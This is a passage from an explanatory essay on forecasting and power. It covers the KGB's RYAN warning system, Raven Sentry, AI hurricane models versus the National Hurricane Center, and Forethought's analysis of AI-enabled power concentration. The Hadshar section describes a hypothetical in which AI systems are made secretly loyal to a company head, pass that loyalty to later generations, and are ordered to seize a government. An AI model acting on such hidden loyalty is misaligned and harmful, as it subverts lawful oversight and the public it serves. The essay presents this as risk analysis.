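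The score measured only how much stronger the United States was than the Soviet Union, not the probability of an attack. A score of 45 was a warning mainly because KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively stronger. That assumption had little historical support, since the United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and hadn't attacked the Soviet Union. The analysts also couldn't check whether 40 was the right threshold, because there were no past nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union to compare it with.

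The result also depended heavily on the weights. Suppose a much simpler model has two factors, and the Soviet Union has 80% of American strength in conventional forces and 30% in technology. With equal weights, it scores 55. If an analyst raises the weight on technology to 70%, the score falls to 45, and at 80% it falls to 40. The country's rating has dropped from fairly secure to critically weak, although neither its forces nor its technology has changed. A Politburo member who saw only the monthly result couldn't have known how much of a change was due to the weights.

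Still, the model may have been roughly right about Soviet weakness and mistaken only about American intentions. American intelligence ran similar simulations and estimated that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required.

The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The KGB had also reportedly told the Politburo in the late 1970s that it couldn't assess the strategic balance without such a model. An agency that says this is hard to challenge, because anyone who rejects the model appears to have no alternative.

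### The signs of an attack

The other half of RYAN was a list of things for spies to watch for. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB and became Soviet leader in November 1982, told a KGB conference that the new American government was preparing for war. The KGB then ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) breaks this job into smaller and smaller tasks. One task is to discover a political decision to attack. A sign of such a decision would be an extraordinary meeting of the National Security Council, the US president's main forum for security policy, and a sign of that meeting would be an unusually large number of official cars parked at the White House. Officers were also to watch for several officials suddenly leaving a dinner or ball at the same time, or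 former presidents arriving in Washington.

The full catalogue had 292 indicators, covering politics, military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe it in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, their commentary on translated papers of the KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. In 1986 the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch reported that it could cover 226 of the indicators, at least partly.

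Nobody has published a document showing how these signs affected the score of 45. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the commentary's three contributors, found no indication that the KGB or Stasi had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights or decided how many would mean an attack was coming. The American board says that even trivial reports entered a database, but not what the program did with them. RYAN therefore looks like two loosely connected systems with one name: one that measured national strength, which changes slowly, and one that tracked preparations in the last days before an attack.

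A long list of signs produces many false alarms unless someone knows how often each sign appears in peacetime. If each of the 226 signs appeared for innocent reasons one day in twenty, headquarters would receive reports of about eleven on an average peaceful day. On some days it would receive many more, because ordinary crises produce several signs together. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1988), a monthly RYAN report, recorded extraordinary National Security Council meetings in May 1988, which were about Panama.

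The KGB knew about this problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that in August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, warned East German colleagues not to let the large number of Western measures deceive them. He also said that the West kept about a third of its nuclear forces permanently ready, so an attack might come without many of the listed signs. The list could therefore produce false alarms and also miss a real attack.

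### How headquarters received the reports it wanted

In February 1983 the KGB told its offices in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. Repeated reports that nothing was happening would have been evidence against an attack, but officers sent what headquarters seemed to want.

According to the American board, none of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the London office was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters.

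In March 1984 the KGB's London chief had an officer report a cruise missile exercise they had read about in a British newspaper. The report reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. KGB officers usually left out their exact sources, so readers in Moscow couldn't easily tell a newspaper story from a secret an agent had stolen. If several offices had reported the same story, their reports could also have looked like independent confirmation.

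Headquarters in Moscow had asked for evidence of blood drives, because a country expecting casualties might collect more blood. Officers in London sent a story about a local campaign for donors, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting.

The story was almost worthless as evidence, because blood drives are common. Suppose an officer can find one in 90% of ordinary months and would certainly find one before an attack. If the chance of an attack was 1% before the report, it should be about 1.1% afterwards. But a reader who wrongly thinks officers can find one in only 10% of ordinary months would put the chance at about 9%. Headquarters needed to know how often Britain held blood drives when it wasn't preparing for war, and the officers' reports usually lacked such context.

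The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the system had become a feedback loop in which anxious leaders asked for more reports, officers sent more, and the reports made the leaders more anxious. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described the same loop, but he was one of the board's sources, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

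The circle also had limits. The London office often missed its two-week deadline, and Moscow had to remind it. By August 1984 the KGB planned to give officers abroad assignments based on the list instead of the list itself, partly to keep the list secret and partly to avoid formulaic reports. Its new RYAN division was also to have a section that assessed whether events really amounted to a crisis. It is unclear how well these precautions worked.

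### Who could have contradicted RYAN?

Officers in London could express doubts about RYAN in conversation, but they left those doubts out of their cables. Ambassadors might have offered Moscow a calmer view, but the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed an instruction telling them not to obstruct KGB or military intelligence work. The American board called the instruction unprecedented. It showed ambassadors whose work the leadership valued, though it didn't forbid them to disagree.

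Civilian experts in Moscow did less to check the leaders' fears than they might have. In the early 1980s many of them thought American policy was hostile but didn't expect it to lead to nuclear war. By early 1983 they seemed gloomier. The board suggests they had noticed that their views differed from official opinion. If so, the leaders were hearing their own fears repeated by supposedly independent experts. But the experts also had new reasons for concern, including American plans to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany.

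The best evidence against an imminent attack probably came from agents inside NATO working for Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service. According to Schaefer and colleagues, their reports didn't fit the picture of an inherently aggressive alliance. Wolf thought RYAN was a waste of time but followed KGB orders. The KGB and Wolf's service knew NATO's crisis procedures in detail. NATO had designed these procedures to give warning of an attack by the Soviet side, but the two services decided that the West could also use them to prepare its own attack, so evidence of defensive preparations could no longer reassure them.

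East Germany's security minister, Erich Mielke, objected to the question RYAN was meant to answer. He wanted RYAN to cover other ways a war might start, especially the one he feared most, a crisis in central Europe that grew into a fight on German soil. The Soviets ignored him, so he would have learned little about that kind of war even from a perfect answer to the KGB's question.

Soviet leaders were freer to disagree, and some did. In the month he launched RYAN, Andropov privately told Mielke that the Americans were preparing for war but weren't willing to start one, though he added that he might be wrong. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, Gromyko said that he didn't think the United States would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that its allies would oppose a first strike. These remarks are strong evidence that the leaders didn't simply accept RYAN's alarm,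 though they may still have feared an attack they thought unlikely.

### Did RYAN frighten the Kremlin in 1983?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders mistook it for preparations for a real attack, and about whether RYAN influenced their reaction.

The American board thought the Soviets were genuinely worried. Soviet air units moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. The air force grounded all flights except intelligence flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. But American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation, and the board admitted it couldn't judge how worried the Soviets were. The National Security Archive (2015), a research organisation that fought for 12 years to get the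 board's report released, says the report shows the war scare was real.

Other American analysts had reached the opposite conclusion closer to the time. In December 1983, CIA analysts judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger and didn't expect a military confrontation soon, according to the National Security Archive. US intelligence dismissed the Soviet warnings as propaganda in two 1984 estimates. But the warnings could have been propaganda and still reflected real fear. A 1997 CIA monograph concludes that Soviet leaders exploited the scare at home, and that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced both their view of the threat and RYAN itself.

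The claim that RYAN played a part in the scare has become harder to defend as more documents have appeared. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the system was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that the Soviets observed the exercise calmly. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues that RYAN began in 1979 as a test of computers for intelligence analysis, started operating only in 1984 and may never have worked fully. He concludes that it can't have reported a supposed NATO attack in 1983, although he accepts that some Soviet military movements that November remain unexplained.

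The Stasi papers support much of this. The KGB set up its central RYAN division only in July 1984, and had filled or reserved just 50 of 300 planned posts. East Germany began systematic collection in 1985. Wolf's note records a warning, based on Soviet experience, that computer projects of this kind might never get beyond the planning stage. This and the American board's account of a large model running since 1979 can't both be right unless the strength model was separate from the warning system that the KGB was discussing with the Germans.

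But officers were already sending RYAN reports in 1983, whether or not Moscow had a working centre to process them. So "not operational" could describe the computer and the central watch office but not the whole effort. The reports may have added to the leaders' fears without starting them. The score of 45 doesn't help settle this, because the board dates it only to "by 1984" and doesn't give the score for November 1983.

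Soviet leaders most likely feared American superiority in general, and RYAN was probably more a product of this fear than a cause of it. It is still unclear whether any of them expected an attack during Able Archer, because the relevant Soviet files remain closed and nobody has been able to verify the telegram in which, according to Gordievsky, Moscow told its offices that an American alert might mean a coming attack.

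The fear faded in late 1984 and early 1985. The American board thought one reason was that the expected attack hadn't come and the search for signs of it had found nothing solid. If so, the absence of an attack eventually corrected the forecast, but only after more than two years in which a mistake could have been fatal. RYAN continued, and the KGB was still producing monthly reports in April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over. The KGB's last chairman, Vadim Bakatin, said the reports amounted to regular statements that no country was planning to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

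American analysts made a similar mistake without a computer model. Their 1984 estimates confidently gave one explanation for Soviet behaviour, and the board criticised them for explaining away facts that didn't fit. It wanted analysts to give each plausible explanation a rough probability and to say how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. With those figures, even a 20% chance that the Soviet fear was real would have been good reason to make the next exercise less alarming. During Able Archer, the officers in charge saw signs of a Soviet alert and chose not to respond in kind. The board says they were right but acted on instinct because nobody had given them guidance.

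### Raven Sentry and the attack that doesn't happen

The US Army's Raven Sentry was closer to today's AI forecasters. American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began developing it in 2019, as troop withdrawals reduced what they could learn on the ground. It used machine learning to find patterns in past insurgent attacks, then looked for similar conditions in unclassified information such as weather, public events, news and social media. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who had served on the intelligence staff in Kabul, described the system in the Army War College's journal *Parameters* in 2024.

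The Economist reported that year that Raven Sentry had reached 70% accuracy by October 2020, meaning that an attack followed 70% of the warnings it rated most probable (80% to 90%). Spahr said this was similar to human analysts' performance, but that the system was much faster. The figure doesn't show how many attacks the system missed. A system that gave ten warnings, seven of them correct, would be 70% accurate by this measure even if it missed a hundred other attacks.

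Analysts used the warnings to decide where to look more closely with other intelligence, so a person could reject a warning before it reached a commander. RYAN's field officers, by contrast, were looking for material that confirmed a warning.

It is hard to tell whether Raven Sentry was overconfident, because a prevented attack looks like a false alarm. Suppose insurgents would have attacked after 85 of every 100 top warnings, but in 15 of those cases they gave up because soldiers had reinforced the target. Attacks would then follow only 70% of the warnings, and a perfectly calibrated system would look overconfident. A system that really was overconfident could have the same record.

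Analysts could partly separate the two by recording what soldiers did after each warning and checking how often attacks followed when no reinforcements arrived in time. The comparison would be imperfect because places that are hard to reinforce may also be easier to attack, and insurgents may have moved an attack elsewhere instead of giving up. The American withdrawal in 2021 ended the project before anyone could build a long record.

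Raven Sentry had many attacks to learn from, but RYAN had none, which made an accuracy score nearly useless. Suppose a forecaster had given a 5% chance of nuclear attack every month for eight years. No attack came, so the forecaster's average Brier score would be 0.0025, almost as good as the perfect score of 0. Yet if each month's risk was independent, those forecasts implied a 99% chance of at least one attack during the eight years. A forecaster who put the risk close to zero would have scored almost the same, even though a government would have behaved very differently depending on which forecast it believed.

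### Public and secret forecasts of war

Forecasts of war can be public. ViEWS, a research project at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts, up to three years ahead, of how many people will die in armed conflicts involving governments, along with its data and methods. Anyone can compare an old forecast with what happened, or change an assumption and see how much the result moves, while nobody outside the KGB could do either with RYAN's score of 45.

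ViEWS is easier to evaluate than RYAN because it forecasts every month for many countries, so many of its forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes. Much of its accuracy comes from predicting that wars already under way will continue, as they usually do. New wars, which governments most want to know about in advance, are rarer and harder to predict.

Openness also has drawbacks in war. A Taliban commander who could read Raven Sentry's warnings would have known which towns to avoid, and a government might not put its best intelligence into a public model. Secrecy is therefore sometimes justified, but then only people inside the institution can check the model, and they may have the same reasons to keep quiet as the officers in London.

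Armed forces are now adopting newer AI for related work. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, a system to help American commanders plan operations and test the plans in simulations. The simulations forecast what would happen if a commander adopted a plan, whereas RYAN was a warning system. Like the British government's use of Mantic, the contract shows that governments want these tools. There is little public evidence of how accurate they are in secret use or how often officials have decided against their forecasts.

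## Weather forecasting as public services adopt AI models

Weather forecasts are public and easy to check, unlike secret military forecasts. They are the strongest counter-example to the argument that people lose control of their affairs by relying on a few forecasters. Farmers, airlines and governments have depended on a handful of forecasting centres for generations without any evident loss of self-government. Two of the most important are the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which a group of mostly European governments funds. Both now use AI models, but Google owns the most accurate model for predicting where hurricanes will go.

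### Why this dependence has done little harm

Taxpayers fund most of the satellites, aircraft and weather stations that forecasters need, and members of the World Meteorological Organization have agreed to share the most important measurements freely. Countries also check their forecasts against each other's data. Britain's Met Office, for example, compares its cyclone forecasts with storm positions from centres in Tokyo, Hawaii and Miami, according to its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*.

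Public ownership doesn't guarantee honesty. In September 2019 President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the National Weather Service's Birmingham office promptly told the public that it didn't. NOAA, the agency that runs the service, criticised the office in an unsigned statement. An independent review later found that NOAA's acting head had violated its scientific-integrity policy. But the forecasts were already public, and within a week everyone could see that the storm had missed Alabama.

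Regular checking makes this kind of interference hard to hide. Every six hours during a storm, the NHC forecasts its position and wind speed for up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares each forecast with what the storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, measure skill as a percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

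skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the paths of past storms. It is more accurate in a season of easily predicted storms, so forecasters get less credit for accurate forecasts in those seasons. In 2025 the NHC's three-day Atlantic forecasts were off by an average of 85.2 nautical miles (158 km), compared with 293.6 (544 km) for the baseline. The NHC's skill was therefore 71%, meaning its average error was 71% smaller than the baseline's.

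The NHC also reports when it misses its accuracy targets. For two-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, its targets were average errors of 52 nautical miles for position and 10 knots for wind speed, but the actual averages were 53.4 and 13.7. The National Hurricane Center (2026) provides a file of individual forecast errors going back to 1970, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. Companies that sell forecasts of wars and elections have no comparable duty to publish their errors.

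The last safeguard is legal. The NHC issues forecasts and warnings, but governors and local officials decide whether the risk justifies ordering an evacuation. Suppose an evacuation costs a town $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if a hurricane hit. Evacuating is worthwhile if the chance of a hit is above 10/100, or 10%. A second town would prevent only $50 million of harm at the same cost, so its threshold is 20%. If the forecast for both is 15%, the first town should evacuate and the second should not.

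This split works only if forecasters report the probability honestly. A forecaster who thought that towns evacuate too readily could report 8% and in effect make the first town's decision for it. The legal split therefore depends on the published error records.

### How an AI weather model works

A conventional forecast starts with an analysis, an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, sets out the steps at ECMWF, from observations through data assimilation to a physics-based forecast. Data assimilation combines new measurements with the previous forecast, because the measurements leave gaps. For a single temperature, the calculation is:

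analysis = forecast + *K* × (measurement − forecast)

*K* = *f*² / (*f*² + *m*²)

Here *f* and *m* are the typical errors of the forecast and the measurement. If the forecast was 20°C, with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer reads 23°C, with a typical error of 1°C, then *K* is 0.8 and the analysis is 22.4°C. Real systems estimate millions of values together. A supercomputer then calculates what happens next, using equations for how air, heat and moisture move.

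An AI model replaces those equations with patterns from past weather. In training, it predicts each past analysis from the one before, and the developers' program adjusts it to reduce the error. To make a forecast, the model repeatedly uses its last prediction as the starting point for the next, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. With six-hour steps, a 15-day forecast takes 60 predictions.

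*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that AI weather models mostly depend on ERA5 and on ECMWF's physics-based analyses, both for training and for making forecasts. ERA5 is a public archive of past weather that ECMWF made by running a modern physics-based system over old observations. AI forecasts therefore still rely on physics-based modeling, even though the AI models don't solve equations of motion. Errors in the archive can also limit the models' accuracy.

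Once trained, AI weather models run quickly and use little energy. ECMWF's AI model uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than its physics-based system, according to ECMWF (2025). Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a cyclone model that makes a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip. Google could therefore increase the number of scenarios it runs for each storm from 50 to 1,000. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening has about a 60% chance of being missed by 50 independent scenarios, but would almost certainly appear in at least one of 1,000.

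Every new forecast needs new observations, so AI doesn't remove the need for the flights that collect them. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the National Hurricane Center's track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect, and they think this is because aircraft were taking extra measurements.

Developers are trying to rely less on physics-based analyses. ECMWF is working on AI forecasts made directly from observations. WeatherNext 3, which Google announced in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), uses live satellite data and learns from weather-station readings and a NASA rainfall dataset. Using observations more directly may free AI forecasters from some physics models, but it makes them more dependent on those observations, most of which governments collect.

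### How accurate are the AI models?

In February 2025 ECMWF began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside its physics-based model. The AI model's errors were 5% to 15% lower for most variables in forecasts several days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026).

AIFS was much worse at predicting how strong hurricanes would become. The meteorologist Michael Lowry says in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that it did worse in 2025 than a simple estimate from past storms. One likely reason is that early AI models smoothed out small features. A model trained to minimise its average error will blur a storm whose position is uncertain, which weakens its predicted winds. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it didn't yet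 apply to the multi-scenario forecasts that hurricane forecasters prefer. Google also trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, which may be why it avoids this weakness.

Cangialosi and colleagues compared forecasts of the same storms at the same times in 2025. The table gives average position errors in nautical miles. The NHC's three-day figure differs from the 85.2 above because this comparison leaves out cases where a model made no forecast.

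| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| NHC official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| European physics model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| American physics model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |

Google's three-day error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller than the NHC's and 35% smaller than the European physics model's. The NHC's small lead at five days means little, because it comes from 59 forecasts of only a few storms. The table also doesn't compare AI with unaided people, since the NHC's forecasters could use Google's predictions. For wind speed three days ahead, Google and the NHC had the same average error in the Atlantic (14.6 knots), but the NHC's error was smaller in the eastern Pacific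 (10.5 knots against 12.9).

Lowry reports that Google still led the NHC in forecasting storm positions in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day position forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than the NHC's, while the two were about level on wind speed. The best wind forecasts came from HCCA, the NHC's method of blending several models and correcting their past biases.

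In October 2026, physics-based models predicted that Hurricane Isaias would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi, while Google's model predicted the Florida Panhandle. The National Hurricane Center matched its forecast closely to Google's from the start, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Isaias hit near Destin, in the Panhandle. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab that ranked Google's models first for Isaias, publicly owned European and American AI models second, and physics-based models third. But Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026), so it is weak evidence of how often relying on an AI model this way succeeds, and the record Pacific season is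 a better test.

The people checking Google's model aren't fully independent of it. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote Google's 2026 paper on the model in *Nature*. So did James Franklin, the former NHC official who compiled Lowry's 2026 figures, and Wallace Hogsett, who founded HurriLab. Nothing suggests that they favoured Google, and the paper needed hurricane experts. More importantly, anyone can check the forecasts without relying on them, because Google's past cyclone forecasts can be downloaded together with the storms' observed paths.

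### Do the NHC's forecasters still decide?

The NHC began using AI models operationally in June 2025. Within 16 months, it was relying heavily on one company's model while a hurricane approached Florida. WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) reports that the NHC had tested the models first. It also had a recent success with Google's model, which in October 2025 helped it predict that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5, the highest category, while the storm was still in Category 1. The NHC had never made such a forecast before, according to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025).

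This deference was based on the models' good record rather than on an explanation of how they work. Lowry told KJZZ, in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), that meteorologists don't know why the models get a forecast right or wrong. Google's researchers don't fully understand how their model predicts wind speeds so well from data with a resolution as coarse as 28 km.

The forecasters still have good reasons to depart from the model. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's forecasts were more accurate than the NHC's but shifted much more. The NHC knowingly accepts lower accuracy scores to avoid such shifts, because a county that has started an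 evacuation can't easily reverse it six hours later.

### Who controls each part

| Part | Who controls it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, aircraft and weather stations | Mostly governments | Weather services share core measurements |
| ERA5 archive | ECMWF, for the EU's Copernicus programme | Anyone |
| AIFS | ECMWF | Anyone |
| Google's 2025 cyclone model and WeatherNext 2 | Google | Anyone, since August 2026 |
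| WeatherNext 3 | Google | Users of Google's products and cloud services |
| Official hurricane warnings | NHC and other national services | Everyone |

When Google released its older models, it published their code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can run them without Google's permission. When it announced WeatherNext 3 a month later, it offered forecasts but didn't mention releasing the weights.

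Google's licence also treats using a forecast differently from checking it afterwards. A prediction for noon on Friday is covered by Google's own terms until 1 p.m. that day, when an open licence takes over. Researchers can then freely study its accuracy, but anyone who wants to act on it before Friday has to accept Google's conditions. An earlier, less generous version of the terms set the limit at 48 hours.

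### Wider access or private ownership?

The case for private models is strongest in countries that can't afford supercomputers. Weather services there can now run one of the world's best cyclone models themselves, and the smallest version of WeatherNext 2 works in a free online notebook. Google also says that WeatherNext 3 brings detailed local forecasts to parts of Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region where conventional regional models were too expensive. Public institutions had mostly not provided such forecasts there, despite having decades to do so.

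The objection is that the public pays for most of the observations, while a company could come to own the best forecasts. If Google keeps releasing old models but holds back new ones, its customers will always have better forecasts than everyone else. An energy trader who knows first that the wind will drop can profit from it. A public service could also end up depending on a supplier that can change its terms.

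The NHC could still manage without Google, though its forecasts would get worse. HCCA, which didn't yet include Google's model in 2025, had an average three-day error in the Atlantic of 87.4 nautical miles, compared with 66.5 for Google's model. At five days HCCA was slightly better, with 162.4 against 173.1. The public AI models and Google's released weights would make up some of the difference. In HurriLab's analysis of Isaias, the current versions of Google's model were almost tied, so holding back the newest one may not give customers much of an advantage yet.

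Budget cuts could do more damage than Google's licence. Project 2025, a conservative policy plan published in 2023, proposed that the National Weather Service focus on gathering data and commercialise its forecasting. In 2025 the service lost several hundred employees to the Trump administration's job cuts, and it launched fewer weather balloons at some sites. A good private model might seem to justify further cuts.

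Spending less on public forecasting would be a mistake if it meant fewer observations, since private models need them too. The case for spending less on supercomputers is stronger, because AI models now often outperform physics-based ones using a fraction of the energy. But the physics-based systems still produce the analyses that most AI models start from, and ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026) says the centre doesn't aim to replace them. A government that gave up its own forecasters would also lose the people who can tell when a private model is wrong. Hogsett led the introduction of AI models at the NHC before he left and started HurriLab in June 2026. His departure is only one case, but public services can lose this kind of expertise even if nobody decides to abolish them.

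### Where the comparison with world events breaks down

Forecasts don't affect storms. If the National Hurricane Center predicts that a hurricane will hit Destin and everyone leaves, the evacuation can save thousands of lives without changing the hurricane's path, so the forecast can still be checked against what happens. By contrast, voters, armies and investors can change the outcome by responding to a forecast, as depositors do when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on it.

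Weather forecasters also get far more practice than people who forecast events such as American presidential elections, which produce one result every four years. The NHC issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms and 298 for the eastern Pacific in 2025, and it could check each of them within five days. It also issued 664 pairs of probabilities that a storm would form in the Atlantic, one for the next two days and one for the next seven. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but storms that the NHC gave a 10% to 30% chance of forming within seven days formed more often than forecast. The NHC could measure that bias after a single season.

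Most people also want a hurricane forecast to be accurate. Residents of Destin may disagree about whether to leave, but few of them gain if others are wrong about the storm's path. In an election or a war, each side can gain by making the other expect defeat. Publicly owned forecasters would face much more pressure over election and war forecasts than the Birmingham office did over Dorian, and they couldn't count on the outcome being known within a week.

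## Three proposals for limiting the power of forecasters

Forecasts of wars, elections and markets lack many of the safeguards that make a public weather service safe to rely on. Carissa Véliz wants people to rely on predictions less. The economist Maximilian Kasy wants democratic control over the resources that produce them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, wants everyone to have good forecasts.

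Forecasting is also part of a wider argument that AI could concentrate power among very few people. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made that argument in a guide that 80,000 Hours published in April 2025 and updated that December.

### How AI could concentrate power

Large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours. A coup fails if enough soldiers refuse to take part. Hadshar expects AI to weaken this limit, because a small group with enough money and computing power could run millions of AI workers that follow its orders.

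The most direct route is a power grab. The head of an AI company might make its systems secretly loyal to him, and have each generation build the same loyalty into the next. If the company then supplied the army, he could one day order those systems to seize the government. A president could do something similar by ordering developers to train military AI to obey him instead of the law. Hadshar said in an 80,000 Hours interview that coups have sometimes succeeded with only about a battalion, because the rest of the army believed the plotters had already won. Each officer who expects a coup to succeed has a reason not to resist, which helps it succeed. If most officers asked the same AI forecaster who would win, its operator might influence the outcome as much as a general could.

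Power could also shift through the economy. Governments need workers, who pay taxes and can strike, but they would need them much less if AI did nearly all the work. Hadshar compares this with the resource curse, in which states that rely on oil or diamonds tend to neglect or exploit their people. Norway has oil and a healthy democracy, but by her rough figures oil supplies about 30% of its government revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have escaped the curse because its institutions were already strong, or because it never depended on oil as heavily. If the second explanation is right, even a strong democracy might not cope with getting almost all its revenue from AI companies.

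Hadshar's remaining route is epistemic disruption, in which people lose the ability to understand events and act in their own interests. This could happen without anyone intending it, if technology changes faster than people can follow. Powerful people could also cause it deliberately, by hiding what they are doing or by slanting the AI systems that everyone else consults.

Hadshar worries most about combinations of power grabs, concentrated wealth and public confusion. A group that takes over a government can direct money and information, a very rich group can buy political influence, and a confused public is less likely to resist either. Her colleague Tom Davidson puts more weight on power grabs. If Hadshar had to choose one area to work on, she would choose public understanding, because people who can see what is happening are better able to resist the other two risks.

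### Why people might fail to stop it

Almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including most people who are rich or powerful now. Hadshar still doubts that they would unite against it, mainly because AI might advance too fast for institutions to respond and people might not understand what was happening until it was too late.

She also thinks it could be hard to tell ordinary collusion between business leaders from a permanent loss of power. Voters might be more worried about war, unemployment or the rights of AI systems. People who own some capital might become so rich that they stop objecting. Some people might welcome concentration, since a sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety.

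These reasons show how an alliance could fail, but not that it probably would. They apply less to rich and powerful people than to the public, because the powerful watch their rivals closely and can pay analysts to help. Hadshar replies that the dangers of AI are also bad for everyone, yet powerful people remain divided over them. She accepts that people would fight hard if they could see the threat clearly and had no more pressing problem. Whether an alliance succeeds therefore depends a lot on who can see the threat coming.

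AI forecasting could make that worse even if nobody lies. The organisations with the most data, computing power and capable models may predict events better than everyone else. Wealthy people could also buy forecasts faster. A billionaire who hires human researchers may wait months for an answer, but could run thousands of copies of an AI system at once.

Forecasting could also help. Hadshar includes it among the AI tools she would like civil society and courts to have, and she wants legislatures and investigative journalists to have access to the best systems. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubted that people would trust AI on politically sensitive subjects, since most users would expect ChatGPT to be biased about its maker, OpenAI. Hadshar answered that journalists and judges may be more important checks on power than the general public, and may have to use AI just to keep up.

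The argument depends on AI becoming much more capable. If AI stayed at its present level, Hadshar would expect only the kind of concentration of power that has happened before. The advance doesn't have to be sudden, and she thinks epistemic disruption may matter more if it is slow, because influence over what people believe takes time to turn into power.

### Véliz: rely less on predictions

In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz tells a story about King Louis XI of France. His astrologer predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week, and she did. The king decided to have the astrologer thrown out of a window, but first asked him how long he would live. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king. Louis spared him, so the forecast saved the astrologer's life whether or not he could see the future.

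Her 2026 book *Prophecy* argues that many predictions work like this. She says a prediction is at best an educated guess, never a fact, because the future hasn't happened yet. A prediction can also be a way of acting on people. Véliz takes this idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them, as when an official marries a couple by pronouncing them married. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), a podcast interview, she says that even a forecast of rain is really advice to take an umbrella.

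People, unlike the weather, react to predictions about themselves. A student whose teacher predicts she will fail may stop trying. When a financial agency predicts trouble for a country, investors may leave and cause the trouble. A forecaster people believe therefore has power over them, and may have an interest in how they react. Because a prediction sounds like a description, listeners may not notice that anyone is exercising power. Véliz concludes that societies should rely less on predictions about people and put more effort into preparing for whatever happens.

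The press has largely praised the book, judging by the reviews BookBrowse collects, and the Financial Times called it "ingenious, scathing and often profound". Martin Cohen is more critical in *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), published in The Philosopher. He objects that some statements about the future already seem to be true, such as that two plus two will equal four tomorrow. Philosophers have argued about this since Aristotle, but Véliz's case hardly depends on it. Anyone can count how often it rains after a forecast of 70%, whether or not there is already a fact about tomorrow's rain. Véliz herself checks a weather app every day, so being a guess can't be enough reason to ignore a prediction.

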